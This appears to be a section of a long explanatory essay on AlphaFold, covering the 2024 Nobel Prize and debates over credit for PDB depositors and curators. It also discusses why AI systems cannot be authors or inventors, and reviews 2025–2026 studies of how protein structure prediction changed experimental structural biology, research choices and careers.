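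On the other side, research normally includes deciding that a question is worth asking, looking for evidence that could prove the answer wrong, and changing one's mind when it does. None of this happens when AlphaFold 2 runs. Most of the 200 million entries in its database are for proteins whose structures nobody had asked about. Sequencing a gene was once publishable research. Laboratories now order it as a service, and nobody credits the sequencing machine with doing research, although its output is reliable enough to count as knowledge.

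The second case better describes what the system does, but the first is right about the value of the result. A confident prediction of a protein's overall fold can be scientific knowledge, because people have tested the method on thousands of proteins it had not seen. Song (2026) similarly attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its connections with scientific communities and their other products, not just to how well a prediction matches the protein. The fine details of a predicted structure remain hypotheses until someone measures them. The research is in building and testing AlphaFold and in how biologists use the structures it predicts.

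## 2024: the Nobel Prize and who received credit

On 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who had led the development of software for predicting or designing proteins. According to the prize's official page, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, Baker received half "for computational protein design", and Hassabis and Jumper, both of Google DeepMind, shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". The prize was worth 11 million Swedish kronor (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024), so Baker received 5.5 million and the other two 2.75 million each.

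### What the prize rewarded

Protein design is structure prediction in reverse, because the designer starts with a shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) dates the breakthrough in design to 2003, when Baker's laboratory published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids. No globular protein in the PDB had the same fold, and no natural protein had a similar sequence. The laboratory made Top7 and solved its crystal structure, which matched the design down to the side chains. It had designed the protein with Rosetta, a program that uses fragments of structures from the PDB, so Baker's half of the prize also depended on that archive.

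The committee credited Hassabis, Jumper and their team with solving the prediction problem for single proteins, but treated how a chain folds as a separate question. It called AlphaFold 2 "an ingenious piece of neural network engineering". It rejected the idea that AlphaFold 2 merely recognises patterns, because a typical protein has vastly more possible shapes than the PDB has examples. The committee thought the network had probably learned something like an energy function, as Gut and Lemmin had concluded from their experiments.

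The committee added that publicly releasing AlphaFold 2's code had contributed decisively to its impact, because other scientists could test it. When the prize was announced, academics were still waiting for AlphaFold 3's code.

### Whose work the prize did not name

The two prizewinning advances needed the work of many other people:

- More than 60,000 people have deposited structures in the PDB, and its curators have checked them.
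- Other biologists and curators built the sequence databases that AlphaFold 2 searches for every prediction. EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, has said that the staff of the sequence catalogue UniProt deserve "huge praise", along with the European PDB team that built the AlphaFold Database's website.
- John Moult, Krzysztof Fidelis and their colleagues ran CASP, where AlphaFold 2 proved its accuracy.
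- Earlier researchers supplied many of the ideas. In 1974 Chou and Fasman used 15 known structures to estimate which amino acids favour helices and which favour strands. Göbel, Sander and colleagues looked for contacts in paired mutations in 1994, and Weigt and colleagues separated direct from indirect links in 2009. In design, Dahiyat and Mayo had a computer choose a new sequence for a 28-amino-acid protein in 1997, six years before Top7.
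- The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, 32 of whom received no share of the prize. Top7's paper has six authors, including Baker.

The committee's 15-page background paper mentions or cites most of these people. It ends by saying that the progress would not have been possible without the structural biologists who filled the PDB. Its reference for the archive itself is a 1977 paper whose nine authors do not include Helen Berman, who helped to found the PDB and later directed the American centre.

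### The argument over the data builders

In RCSB PDB's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), the PDB partnership congratulated the winners and pointed out that PDB data had provided the training sets for their methods. A few days later, RCSB PDB's *Interview with Director Emerita Helen Berman* (2024) added that the achievements "also celebrate" the depositors and the archive, though neither statement asked for a share of the prize.

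Berman told *Nature* that without the PDB, AlphaFold "would have been extremely difficult". She pointed out that expert curators had checked the data and that computers could read all of it. *The success of protein structure prediction software depended on the solved structures* (2024), a post on the biochemistry blog Sandwalk, quotes the interview and goes further, arguing that governments paid for most of the structures and most of the archive. It adds that universities hired structural biologists in the 1980s and 1990s and trained thousands of students in their laboratories, long before anyone could have built AlphaFold.

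Duran-Frigola (2024), in *Community, Code, and Chemistry*, goes further and suggests that DeepMind can move between fields because its algorithms stay more or less the same and only the data change. AlphaFold's history counts against this. AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 were trained on versions of the PDB from about the same date, yet AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate. The environmental sequences used by AlphaFold 2 explain only a small part of the gain, so most of it must have come from the new design.

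One reply to the critics is that the prize was for a specific advance. Every prediction group could download the PDB, but only DeepMind reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020. By the same reasoning, the makers of a microscope do not share in every prize for discoveries made with it. But the comparison is imperfect, because AlphaFold 2's abilities came from the structures that researchers had deposited in the PDB, whereas a microscope contains none of its users' earlier findings.

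Another reply is that the rules didn't allow more winners. The Nobel Foundation's statutes, quoted in Scientific American, let the academy split a prize equally between two works and reward two or three people jointly, but not divide the money among more than three people. That limit ruled out a prize for 60,000 depositors. The equal split between works also explains the unequal shares, since design and prediction each got half and two people shared the half for prediction.

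The academy could still have given the whole prize for prediction and named Moult or Berman as the third laureate. Outsiders cannot know whether it considered this, because the *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* keep the deliberations secret and bar the release of material on a named person's research during that person's lifetime.

The third reply is that depositors had already been rewarded. Berman and Burley count 78,334 papers that had described PDB structures by January 2023, which together had 5.6 million citations. The most popular structure, of the spool-like particle that DNA winds around in cells, had more than 4,500 citations. Some depositors had also won Nobel Prizes for their structures.

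This argument works fairly well for the average depositor. A crystallographer who published a structure in 1995 got a paper, perhaps a job, and the use of everyone else's structures. It works less well for people who solved unfamiliar proteins. About 16% of the archive, some 32,000 structures, had no paper, and the share was far higher at the structural-genomics centres, which looked for new protein families. Variety seems to be what matters most in training data for prediction networks, so the people who solved some of the most useful structures received the least credit.

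Curators have the strongest case for more credit. They make the archive reliable, but they are not normally named as authors on papers about the structures they check. The Institute of Biotechnology of the Czech Academy of Sciences' *From Data Quality to Nobel Discovery* (2024) stresses their importance to AlphaFold, although its announcement mistakenly calls the award the physics prize. Curators surely deserve more credit than they received, but it is hard to say how much more because nobody has measured how much worse AlphaFold would have been with uncurated data.

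### What each kind of credit can record

Scientists receive credit in several ways, each designed for a different purpose.

| Form of credit | Who receives it | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | People who did the study and answer for it | A role in one study | Earlier work that the study used |
| Citation of a paper | The paper's authors | That later authors drew on it | Unpublished structures, curation |
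| Citation of a dataset | The depositor, or the authors of a paper about the archive | Use of an entry or of the archive | Use inside a trained model, unless its makers list the entries |
| Nobel Prize in science | At most three people | A judgement that an advance mattered | Everyone else who took part |
| Patent | People who conceived the invention | Whose idea it was | Tools and data |

Authorship has the most explicit rules. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets rules that many journals follow. An author must have contributed substantially to the study's design or data, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for its accuracy. Acquiring data can satisfy the first condition. But someone who deposited a structure in 1995 would not qualify as an author of the AlphaFold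 2 paper, because they did not write or approve it and could hardly answer for its accuracy.

Contributors who don't qualify as authors belong in the acknowledgements. Acknowledging everyone who contributed to the PDB would be impractical, though, because the committee advises editors to require written permission from each person a paper acknowledges, which would mean collecting 60,000 signatures.

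Scientists can cite the archive in one line, but the credit goes to whoever wrote the cited paper. The American centre's paper from 2000 had more than 30,000 citations by January 2025, but a curator who joined in 2010 gets no credit from them. Citations also reflect only a small part of the archive's use. People and programs downloaded more than 3.1 billion structure files in 2023, and about 500 other databases redistribute PDB data, so a scientist may rely on the archive without knowing it.

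The same is true of patents. By June 2022 about 10,000 US patents mentioned the PDB, up from roughly 6,500 five years earlier. A mention gives the depositor no rights or income. The AlphaFold Database could not exist without the PDB, but its licence requires users to name their source and the PDB's does not.

### Why AlphaFold cannot be an author or an inventor

None of these channels allows for a contributor that is not a person. The ICMJE refuses to list chatbots and similar tools as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. This reason would apply however much a system had contributed. If a prediction turns out to be wrong, AlphaFold cannot investigate the mistake, correct the paper or lose its reputation.

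The committee has since added a section on AI, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which also tells authors not to cite an AI system as an author. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), from the publisher of *Nature*, forbid assigning authorship or accountability to AI or presenting an AI-generated hypothesis as a human one. They allow authors to use AI to find patterns or suggest experiments if the authors check the results and disclose what they did.

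In the Vienna group's work on fertilisation, for example, AlphaFold-Multimer ranked the protein pairs, so the methods section has to describe its use. The biologists are the authors because they chose the proteins, ran the experiments and can answer for the conclusions. A stricter rule in ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* forbids citing AI-generated material as a primary source. Read literally, it might rule out citing a predicted structure as evidence. The committee presumably had chatbots and image generators in mind, since those are its examples, but the wording does not distinguish generated text from a structure with tested confidence scores.

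Patent law leads to the same result for a different reason. US courts ask who conceived the invention, meaning who had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells examiners that only a human can conceive an invention, and that AI systems are tools comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. Neither AlphaFold nor the PDB can therefore be named as an inventor on a patent.

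The guidance replaced a version from February 2024 that used the test for joint inventors to decide whether a human had contributed enough. The office now applies that test only to cases with several humans, because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. Because the underlying case law is the same, the patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to grant patents more readily.

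Stephen Thaler brought the main cases on whether an AI system can be an inventor. He has applied for patents in many countries, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The US appeals court that handles patents ruled against him in 2022. Britain's Supreme Court did so in December 2023, though Insurance Journal (2023) notes that the British judges left open whether inventions made by an autonomous machine should be patentable. SOFTIC, a software-law centre, reports that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, and that a lower court had called for legislation to settle the question. South Africa, which registered the patent without examining it, is the exception according to the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *DABUS Case in Japan Inventorship of AI Inventions* (2025). India refused his application, and Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance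 vs India's DABUS Position* (2026) describes his appeal there as still pending in August 2026. The US Supreme Court also declined to hear Thaler's copyright case on a work made by AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

These inventorship rules are easy to apply to most discoveries made with AlphaFold. Suppose a chemist looks up the predicted structure of a parasite's enzyme, notices a pocket and designs a molecule to block it. The chemist is the inventor because the chemist conceived the molecule. DeepMind's engineers and the people who deposited structures of related enzymes in the PDB almost certainly are not inventors, because they contributed nothing to the idea of this particular molecule.

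Inventorship is harder to establish when an AI system proposes the molecule itself. If the chemist only asks for something that blocks the enzyme and files a patent on the first answer, it is doubtful that any human conceived it. A court could then cancel the patent even if the chemist had followed the patent office's guidance, which does not bind judges. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, adds that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent. The firm advises companies to record their prompts and any creative selection or testing that people did afterwards. Where no human inventor is apparent, it suggests considering secrecy instead. If many companies chose secrecy, fewer AI-made discoveries would reach the public record, although patents are meant to encourage disclosure.

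### Could training data earn credit?

AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 132,000 structures, but depositors cannot tell from any form of credit in general use whether theirs were included. It would be a mistake for the PDB to remedy this with a licence requiring developers to credit every depositor. Readers would learn almost nothing from a list of tens of thousands of names, and the archive is valuable partly because people can combine and reuse its data without conditions.

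A more ambitious idea is to measure how much each structure contributed to the network's accuracy. The obvious method is to retrain the network without a structure and see how much accuracy falls, but this fails when the archive contains near-duplicates. If either of two similar structures is enough to teach the network a fold, removing one doesn't reduce accuracy, so both get zero credit. Machine learning researchers have borrowed a fairer measure from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages how much a structure improves accuracy when it is added to the training set, over every possible order of adding the structures. Whichever of the two similar structures is added first gets the credit for the fold, and each is first in half of the orders, so they share the credit equally.

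Calculating this for single structures would take far too much computation, and each structure's share would be tiny. If all 132,000 structures shared OpenFold's best average lDDT of 0.83 equally, each share would be about 0.000006. The calculation makes more sense for large groups, such as all the structures from one programme. A funder could reasonably want to know whether the Protein Structure Initiative's unfamiliar proteins improved prediction more than the same number of ordinary ones.

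The most practical step is for developers to publish the identifiers of the entries they trained on. Each PDB entry already has one, so the archive could show depositors which models had used their structures, and a laboratory could report the total in a grant application. The list would not measure importance, and HIV-1 protease would count hundreds of times, but it would give some recognition to the 32,000 structures that never had a paper. If each entry also named its curator, the list could credit the people who checked the data.

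## 2025 and 2026: measured effects on experimental structure work

Economists and other researchers have used the PDB's records to study how the laboratories that supplied AlphaFold's training data have responded to it. Each entry lists its deposition date, the experimental method and, for most recent crystal structures, the model the crystallographer started from. The studies compare laboratories' work before and after July 2021, when DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and the first predicted structures. Researchers generally agree that prediction has not replaced experiments, but disagree about whether it has led laboratories towards unfamiliar proteins or back to ones they already knew.

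### How many structures laboratories deposited

In their study of AlphaFold, Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures deposited from 2017 to March 2024. They left out structures of the COVID-19 virus to avoid mistaking the pandemic's effect for AlphaFold's, and kept only one structure when a team deposited many near-identical ones on the same day. They also excluded the last year of the data, because depositors can keep an entry hidden for up to a year. This left 61,638 structures.

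Laboratories deposited experimental structures at the same rate after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021 as before, or perhaps slightly faster, which suggests that biologists did not accept predictions in place of experiments. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. The number of papers reporting structures also held steady, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. As Hill put it in Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, structural biologists "are still doing what they were doing in many ways".

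Hill and Stein consider two explanations. People who have spent a career learning to determine structures, many of them in permanent jobs, may prefer to carry on even when the result adds little to a prediction. Or the experiments may still supply information that predictions lack, such as the shape a protein takes when it binds a particular drug. The steady flow of papers into leading journals favours the second explanation, although the referees may share the preference for experimental work.

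A steady total number of deposits rules out a collapse in experimental work, but AlphaFold may still have had a smaller effect in either direction. Cryo-EM was expanding quickly in these years because of better detectors and software. Without AlphaFold, deposits might have grown faster or fallen, so estimating its effect requires a comparison group.

### Comparing users with other researchers

In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared people. They work at the Innovation Growth Lab, part of the British foundation Nesta. According to its *Impacts of AI in Science*, the lab did the study on commission, with support from Google DeepMind, and kept full control of the method, analysis and report.

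The study identified AlphaFold users by following chains of citations from three core AlphaFold papers and separating citations that indicate use of the method from those that give background. Users may already have been unusually productive, so Ampudia Vicente and Richardson used coarsened exact matching. This technique sorts researchers into broad groups by earlier characteristics, such as having published between ten and twenty papers, and compares users only with non-users in the same group. The study also looked at people who had taken up other influential new methods in structural biology, since early adopters of any method may differ from their colleagues.

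AlphaFold 2 users submitted structures to the PDB at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline for ordinary structural biology. Researchers who had adopted other new methods showed smaller increases, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects AlphaFold 2 users' tendency to adopt new methods.

Part of the 45% to 49% probably reflects which researchers use AlphaFold. Matching on past records can't account for what a researcher is about to do. A laboratory that has just grown good crystals of a difficult protein, for example, has a strong reason to try AlphaFold, but it was likely to deposit a structure soon anyway. People also count as users only once they have published a paper that cites AlphaFold, which favours those with results to report. Richardson and Ampudia (2025) reported in an earlier conference abstract, in *AI in science*, that the gains were concentrated among experienced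 researchers and heads of laboratories.

Even if AlphaFold caused the whole difference, the effect on the field would be much smaller. If a fifth of depositors used it and each deposited 47% more, while everyone else deposited as many structures as before, total deposits would rise by about 9%. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in Hill and Stein's counts.

### Comparing well-predicted proteins with the rest

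Mohnen and Gans compared proteins instead of people, which avoids the problem that researchers choose whether to use AlphaFold. They followed 530,495 proteins from a curated catalogue between 2017 and 2025. AlphaFold 2 made a prediction for nearly all of them, but some predictions were much more useful than others, so Mohnen and Gans measured each protein's coverage, the share of its amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70. Coverage averaged 87%.

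Their method is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. For the number of depositions Y on protein p in year t, they estimated:

E[Yₚₜ] = exp( αₚ + λₜ + β · Postₜ · Cₚ + ψ · Postₜ · Xₚ )

αₚ accounts for everything about a protein that stays the same, and λₜ for anything that affected all proteins in a given year. Postₜ is 1 after 2021 and 0 before, and Cₚ is the protein's coverage. Xₚ is a set of seven characteristics that might have changed a protein's prospects after 2021 regardless of AlphaFold, such as its length, the size of its family and whether it sits in a membrane.

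The estimate of β for all depositions was about 0.34, which means that a protein with full coverage received about 41% more depositions after 2021 than it would have with no coverage (exp(0.34) ≈ 1.41). Few proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing the best-covered and worst-covered quarters is more realistic. Their coverage differs by 0.39, which corresponds to an increase of about 14% (exp(0.34 × 0.39) ≈ 1.14).

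This 41% is a relative figure, so it doesn't conflict with the steady total. Suppose laboratories deposit 100 structures of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones each year. If they later deposit 117 and 83, the total is still 200, but the ratio of the first group to the second has risen by 41%. The method cannot show whether total deposits rose, because λₜ absorbs any change common to all proteins.

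The two studies also cover different years. Hill and Stein's data end in early 2024, while Mohnen and Gans found that the difference between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins grew steadily and was about 84% by 2025. The studies also seem to use different units. Mohnen and Gans report 372,413 depositions in the PDB's whole history, far more than its number of entries, so they apparently count a complex of several proteins once for each protein. Their results were similar when they used only depositions containing a single protein.

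A more serious reservation is that the unadjusted data show the opposite pattern, with total depositions rising most for the proteins AlphaFold 2 predicted worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to the growth of cryo-EM, which let laboratories solve many large proteins and membrane proteins that AlphaFold 2 covers less well. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the 41% figure depends on how well the adjustment for seven characteristics accounts for the growth of cryo-EM. Their result for follow-up work, meaning new structures of proteins that already had one, is more reliable because it also appears in the unadjusted data. Among the 22,578 proteins with a structure from before 2017, full coverage raised the rate of new depositions by 64%.

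### Crystals of proteins without a homolog

The clearest evidence that AlphaFold helped experimenters comes from molecular replacement. About three-quarters of the structures Hill and Stein studied came from X-ray crystallography, and crystallographers had used molecular replacement for 87% of those. For each protein, Hill and Stein searched the structures already public at the time for the most similar sequence.

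| Closest solved relative | Used molecular replacement before AlphaFold 2 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable similarity | Just under 50% | +21 percentage points |
| Up to 33% identical | Just over 70% | +12 points |
| More than 33% identical | About 90% or more | +5 to +7 points |

Almost half of the crystallographers whose protein had no detectable relative were already using a technique that needs one. Some may have used an unreleased structure from their own laboratory, or a protein with a similar shape but a dissimilar sequence.

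Hill and Stein then split the structures at 30% sequence identity, a common rule of thumb for whether a homolog is close enough to use. Before AlphaFold 2, crystallographers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points more often when they had a close homolog than when they did not. This gap began to close only after the release and was below 10 points by early 2024.

The timing suggests that AlphaFold was responsible, and the crystallographers' records support this. The PDB asks them to report their starting model, and about 90% of those who use molecular replacement do so. Before the release, more than 98% of the reported models came from the PDB. By the end of the period, crystallographers had started from an AlphaFold model for over half of the structures without a homolog, compared with about 10% of those with one.

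But only 13% of the structures in the sample lacked a homolog, so most crystallographers saw a smaller change. Mohnen and Gans estimate that full coverage raised the number of crystal structures by 34%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. AlphaFold seems to have changed crystallographers' methods more than the number of structures they solve.

The effect on output may be larger in cryo-EM, where researchers fit predicted structures into their maps. Hill and Stein could not trace this practice well in the PDB's records, but Mohnen and Gans found that full coverage raised cryo-EM depositions by 68%. They suggest that crystallographers gained less because they could often start from a homolog, whereas building a model into a cryo-EM map from scratch takes a lot of work.

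### Adoption and the quality of structures

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, measured how quickly laboratories took up AlphaFold 2 by checking whether the papers associated with 245,396 PDB structures cited it. By 2024, the papers for 20.5% of new structures did. Citation was nearly twice as common for cryo-EM structures (38.7%) as for crystal structures (20.2%). These last two figures probably come from a narrower set of structures, since together they imply an overall share above 20.5%.

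Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it approached a ceiling. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp[−r(t − t₀)])

K is the ceiling on adoption, r sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the time of fastest growth. Sun and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first 18 months of data, and it correctly predicted that adoption would level off. AlphaFold spread unusually fast, but apparently in the same pattern as many earlier tools.

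In 2024, most new structures still came from papers that did not cite AlphaFold 2, though citations are only a rough guide to how many papers used it.

The structures from papers that cited AlphaFold 2 had worse R-free values on average, meaning that the finished models agreed less well with the measurements. Sun and colleagues found that these structures also had worse resolution, which AlphaFold could hardly have caused, because resolution depends mainly on the crystal and the X-ray data. Among structures of the same resolution, those from papers citing AlphaFold 2 had neither better nor worse R-free values than the rest. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that starting from a prediction makes researchers careless or biases the result.

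This is probably because laboratories use AlphaFold for difficult proteins, which tend to give poor crystals. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that AlphaFold users' structures had lower resolution and covered more unusual proteins. Laboratories may now be able to solve structures from weak data sets they would once have abandoned, which would lower the average quality of the archive but add structures it would otherwise lack. R-free measures only overall agreement with the data, though, so it could miss a mistake in a small region copied from the prediction.

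### Whether laboratories chose unfamiliar proteins

A tool that makes difficult proteins easier to solve might encourage laboratories to work on more of them. To test this, Sun and colleagues grouped proteins whose sequences are at least 70% identical. They counted a structure as novel if it was deposited within a year of the first structure from its group. They allowed the year because laboratories choose their targets well before they deposit results. They also counted all the structures a team deposited on the same day as one project.

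Before AlphaFold 2's release, the novel share of the average project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The study also measured how unequally laboratories spread their attention across proteins, using the Gini coefficient, which had been rising before 2021 and then levelled off.

The 4.4-point figure is based on the assumption that the decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line. A share cannot fall at the same rate forever, so the decline might have slowed anyway. Sun and colleagues show that the change occurred mainly among proteins with high pLDDT, which supports a link with AlphaFold. Papers that cited AlphaFold 2 also covered 38% more novel sequences than papers from the same years that did not, and the latter group showed no clear break in the trend.

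The comparison between papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Crystallographers studying unfamiliar proteins have the greatest need for a predicted starting model, so they would cite AlphaFold more often even if it had no influence on which proteins they chose. The field-wide halt is more informative because it doesn't depend on which papers cite AlphaFold.

Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied how often proteins with no structure before 2017 received their first one, which happened to about 0.2% of them a year. Higher coverage did not make this more likely. They estimated a 31% fall for a fully covered protein, but advise caution because part of the decline began before AlphaFold 2. They still found a fall when they repeated the analysis as if the release had happened in 2016, perhaps because laboratories had already solved the easiest proteins.

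Each study uses its own definition of a new target and its own comparison:

| Study | What counts as new | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | No recent-enough rival: nothing at least 70% identical until a year before | Trend before 2021 | Decline stopped |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Unlike other structures in the PDB | Users and baseline researchers | More among users |
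| Mohnen and Gans | First structure of that protein | Well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins | No rise |
| Mohnen and Gans | First structure in a family of similar sequences | As above | 49% lower |
| Mohnen and Gans | Fold not seen before in the PDB | As above | 62% lower |

Sun and colleagues would count a newly solved protein as novel even if its closest solved relative is 60% identical. But such a protein is an easy target for molecular replacement and almost certainly has a familiar fold. Mohnen and Gans would say that it fills in a region already explored.

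Their own estimates suggest that AlphaFold encouraged work on such proteins. They measure distance as roughly one minus the share of identical amino acids, adding up the steps when the connection runs through intermediate relatives. The effect of full coverage on a protein's yearly chance of a first structure, in percentage points, is about:

0.4 − 0.4 × distance

For the protein in the example, the distance is about 0.4 and the effect is +0.24 points, which is large compared with the usual 0.2%. Beyond a distance of about 1, the effect turns negative, and more than half of the unsolved proteins are that far away. A simpler comparison, which sorted proteins into three groups by distance, points in the same direction, but its effect for the closest group is only slightly positive.

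The definition probably explains only part of the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds. The samples also differ. Mohnen and Gans studied only curated proteins known before 2017, while Sun and colleagues included every protein that laboratories deposited. Only Sun and colleagues could therefore detect whether AlphaFold led biologists to obscure bacterial proteins outside the curated catalogue.

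The studies also rest on different ideas of what AlphaFold changes. Sun and colleagues focus on the chance that an experiment succeeds, and define the gain from a prediction as:

r(z) = chance of success with AlphaFold / chance of success without it

Here z is the protein's distance from existing knowledge. If AlphaFold raises the chance of success from 60% to 66% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 20% for a remote one, r is 1.1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the remote protein becomes relatively more attractive. Consistent with this, the use of molecular replacement increased most for proteins without relatives.

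Mohnen and Gans accept that AlphaFold makes experiments cheaper, but add that it also makes some less worthwhile. A protein's first experimental structure mainly shows its overall shape, which a good prediction already supplies. A laboratory might therefore find a remote protein much easier to solve but have less reason to solve it. This seems to be the better account of the incentives, though it doesn't settle which effect is larger.

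### What laboratories did with familiar proteins

If a prediction already supplies a protein's overall shape, laboratories can be expected to do more experiments that start from that shape to find something else. Mohnen and Gans sorted the follow-up structures by what they added. Structures showing a new shape of the protein or a biologically relevant ligand rose by 98% for fully covered proteins. Those that extended or sharpened what was already known rose by only 23%, and that estimate is uncertain.

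The largest increase, 176%, was in structures that repeated an already measured region without adding anything new. Some laboratories may have wanted to confirm an important prediction before relying on it, or AlphaFold may have made repeats so easy that laboratories deposited more of them. Mohnen and Gans cannot fully separate the two explanations. They think easier repeats are unlikely to be the main cause, because molecular replacement would make crystal structures in particular easier to solve, and those did not clearly increase.

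Laboratories that had already worked on a protein increased their follow-up depositions by 138%, compared with 58% for laboratories new to it. Companies increased theirs by 248% and academic laboratories by 72%, but companies had previously deposited so few structures that most of the additional ones came from academic laboratories. The difference between companies and academic laboratories could be partly due to chance.

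According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian's 2026 working paper *AI in the Lab* suggests that structural biologists moved away from well-predicted proteins (those with an average pLDDT above 90) relative to similar proteins. The shift was strongest where few other scientists had a use for the structure. Hill and Stein themselves found almost no such shift in the field as a whole. The average pLDDT of the proteins that laboratories solved fell by one point, while individual proteins typically differed from the average by more than ten.

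Mohnen and Gans note that Qian's decline appears in X-ray work on the most confidently predicted proteins. They argue that this is compatible with their own finding of more work on well-covered proteins, for which their threshold is a pLDDT of 70. A model at that level is good enough to solve a crystal structure but leaves plenty to find out, whereas one above 90 may be good enough to replace an experiment, particularly when nobody needs the details. AlphaFold may therefore have replaced some experiments on the most confidently predicted proteins while encouraging others, with little effect on the total.

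### Structural biologists' careers

In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu (2026) compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields before and after AlphaFold 2. Relative to the others, structural biologists did not publish more papers afterward, but their new projects received 10% more citations, they published 4% more in high-impact journals, and they moved away from their earlier lines of research.

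Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report larger gains for AlphaFold's users. Individual researchers published 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more, and papers that built on AlphaFold 2 had 25% to 30% more citations. Selection probably explains some of the difference from Yu's results, since Yu included structural biologists who never used AlphaFold. Papers that built on other recent advances in structural biology had a similar citation advantage, so much of that advantage may come from working on a fashionable topic.

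The gains were also uneven. Yu found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to incorporate AlphaFold 2 successfully into their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened. This fits the earlier finding that AlphaFold's benefits went mainly to experienced researchers and heads of laboratories. Although the predictions are free, newcomers may lack the equipment, staff and money that established laboratories have to follow them up.

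After AlphaFold 2, papers on protein structures also had lead authors with more years of experience on average, perhaps because a first structure of an ordinary protein, once enough for a doctorate, may no longer be enough for a paper. If so, young structural biologists have lost a traditional way into the field. But the average would also rise if experienced scientists from outside the field began to publish structures, which would be much less worrying.

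### Training data for later systems

AlphaFold was trained on the results of past experiments, and it now influences which experiments laboratories choose. Those experiments will in turn supply training data for future prediction systems. Mohnen and Gans worry about this loop, which runs through human decisions. AI researchers have found that in a similar loop, where models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, rare cases gradually disappear.

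Some of their findings on follow-up work are favorable for those systems. Full coverage raised depositions showing new shapes of a protein by 41% and those with biologically relevant ligands by 22%. AlphaFold 2 left out both, so its successors need this kind of data. But first structures from a family fell by 49% and new folds by 62%, which would leave later systems with fewer examples of unfamiliar proteins. When Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold, the variety of training structures had mattered more than their number.

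Mohnen and Gans describe the problem as a missing reward. Let τ be the value of a structure to later prediction systems, and θ the share of it that the laboratory or its funder takes into account. The part that nobody rewards is:

missing reward = (1 − θ) × τ

Suppose a laboratory can do a follow-up study worth 50 to itself and 20 to later systems, or solve a remote protein worth 40 to itself and 100 to later systems. If it counts a tenth of the value to later systems, it compares 50 + 2 with 40 + 10 and chooses the follow-up. If it counted the full value, it would compare 70 with 140 and choose the remote protein.

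The problem is older than AlphaFold, and the Protein Structure Initiative was an attempt to correct it. Mohnen and Gans argue that AlphaFold makes it worse by increasing the rewards for follow-up work and reducing the incentive to solve a remote protein for the first time. They suggest that public consortia, grants and prizes could fund these first structures, and that companies developing new prediction systems might also have reasons to fund them.

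The theory is more convincing than the evidence that the archive is narrowing. The falls of 49% and 62% are for well-predicted proteins relative to poorly predicted ones, so they do not mean that laboratories now deposit 62% fewer new folds. Some of the decline may also have begun before 2021, as it did for first structures. Sun and colleagues found that the long decline in novel targets stopped, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid narrowing of the field.

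Mohnen and Gans also do not claim that later systems will be less accurate. Accuracy will also depend on the systems' design, private collections of structures, and how much they can learn from other systems' predictions. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a network on structures from before 2021 and another on the same number from after 2021, then compare their accuracy on unfamiliar proteins.

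## 2025 and 2026: measured effects on wider biology and drug research

Most biologists who use protein structures never determine one themselves. They study what a protein does, which tissues make it or how it contributes to a disease, and a structure helps them choose which part to mutate or which interaction partner to look for. If these researchers now rely on AlphaFold routinely, it may well have changed which proteins they write about.

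### Proteins that gained a structure overnight

Hill and Stein tested this by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that did not. One of the chains in human haemoglobin, for example, had been solved long before the AlphaFold Database opened in July 2021, so biologists learned little from its prediction. For an unsolved protein, the prediction could be the first detailed picture of its shape. If such pictures are useful, research on unsolved proteins should have grown relative to research on solved ones.

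Hill and Stein took their proteins from SwissProt, the part of the UniProt catalogue that curators check by hand. SwissProt includes almost all human proteins. They dropped proteins with no entry in the AlphaFold Database, such as viral proteins, which left 546,646. Only about 8% of these had an experimental structure before the release, so the release could add the most information about the other 92%.

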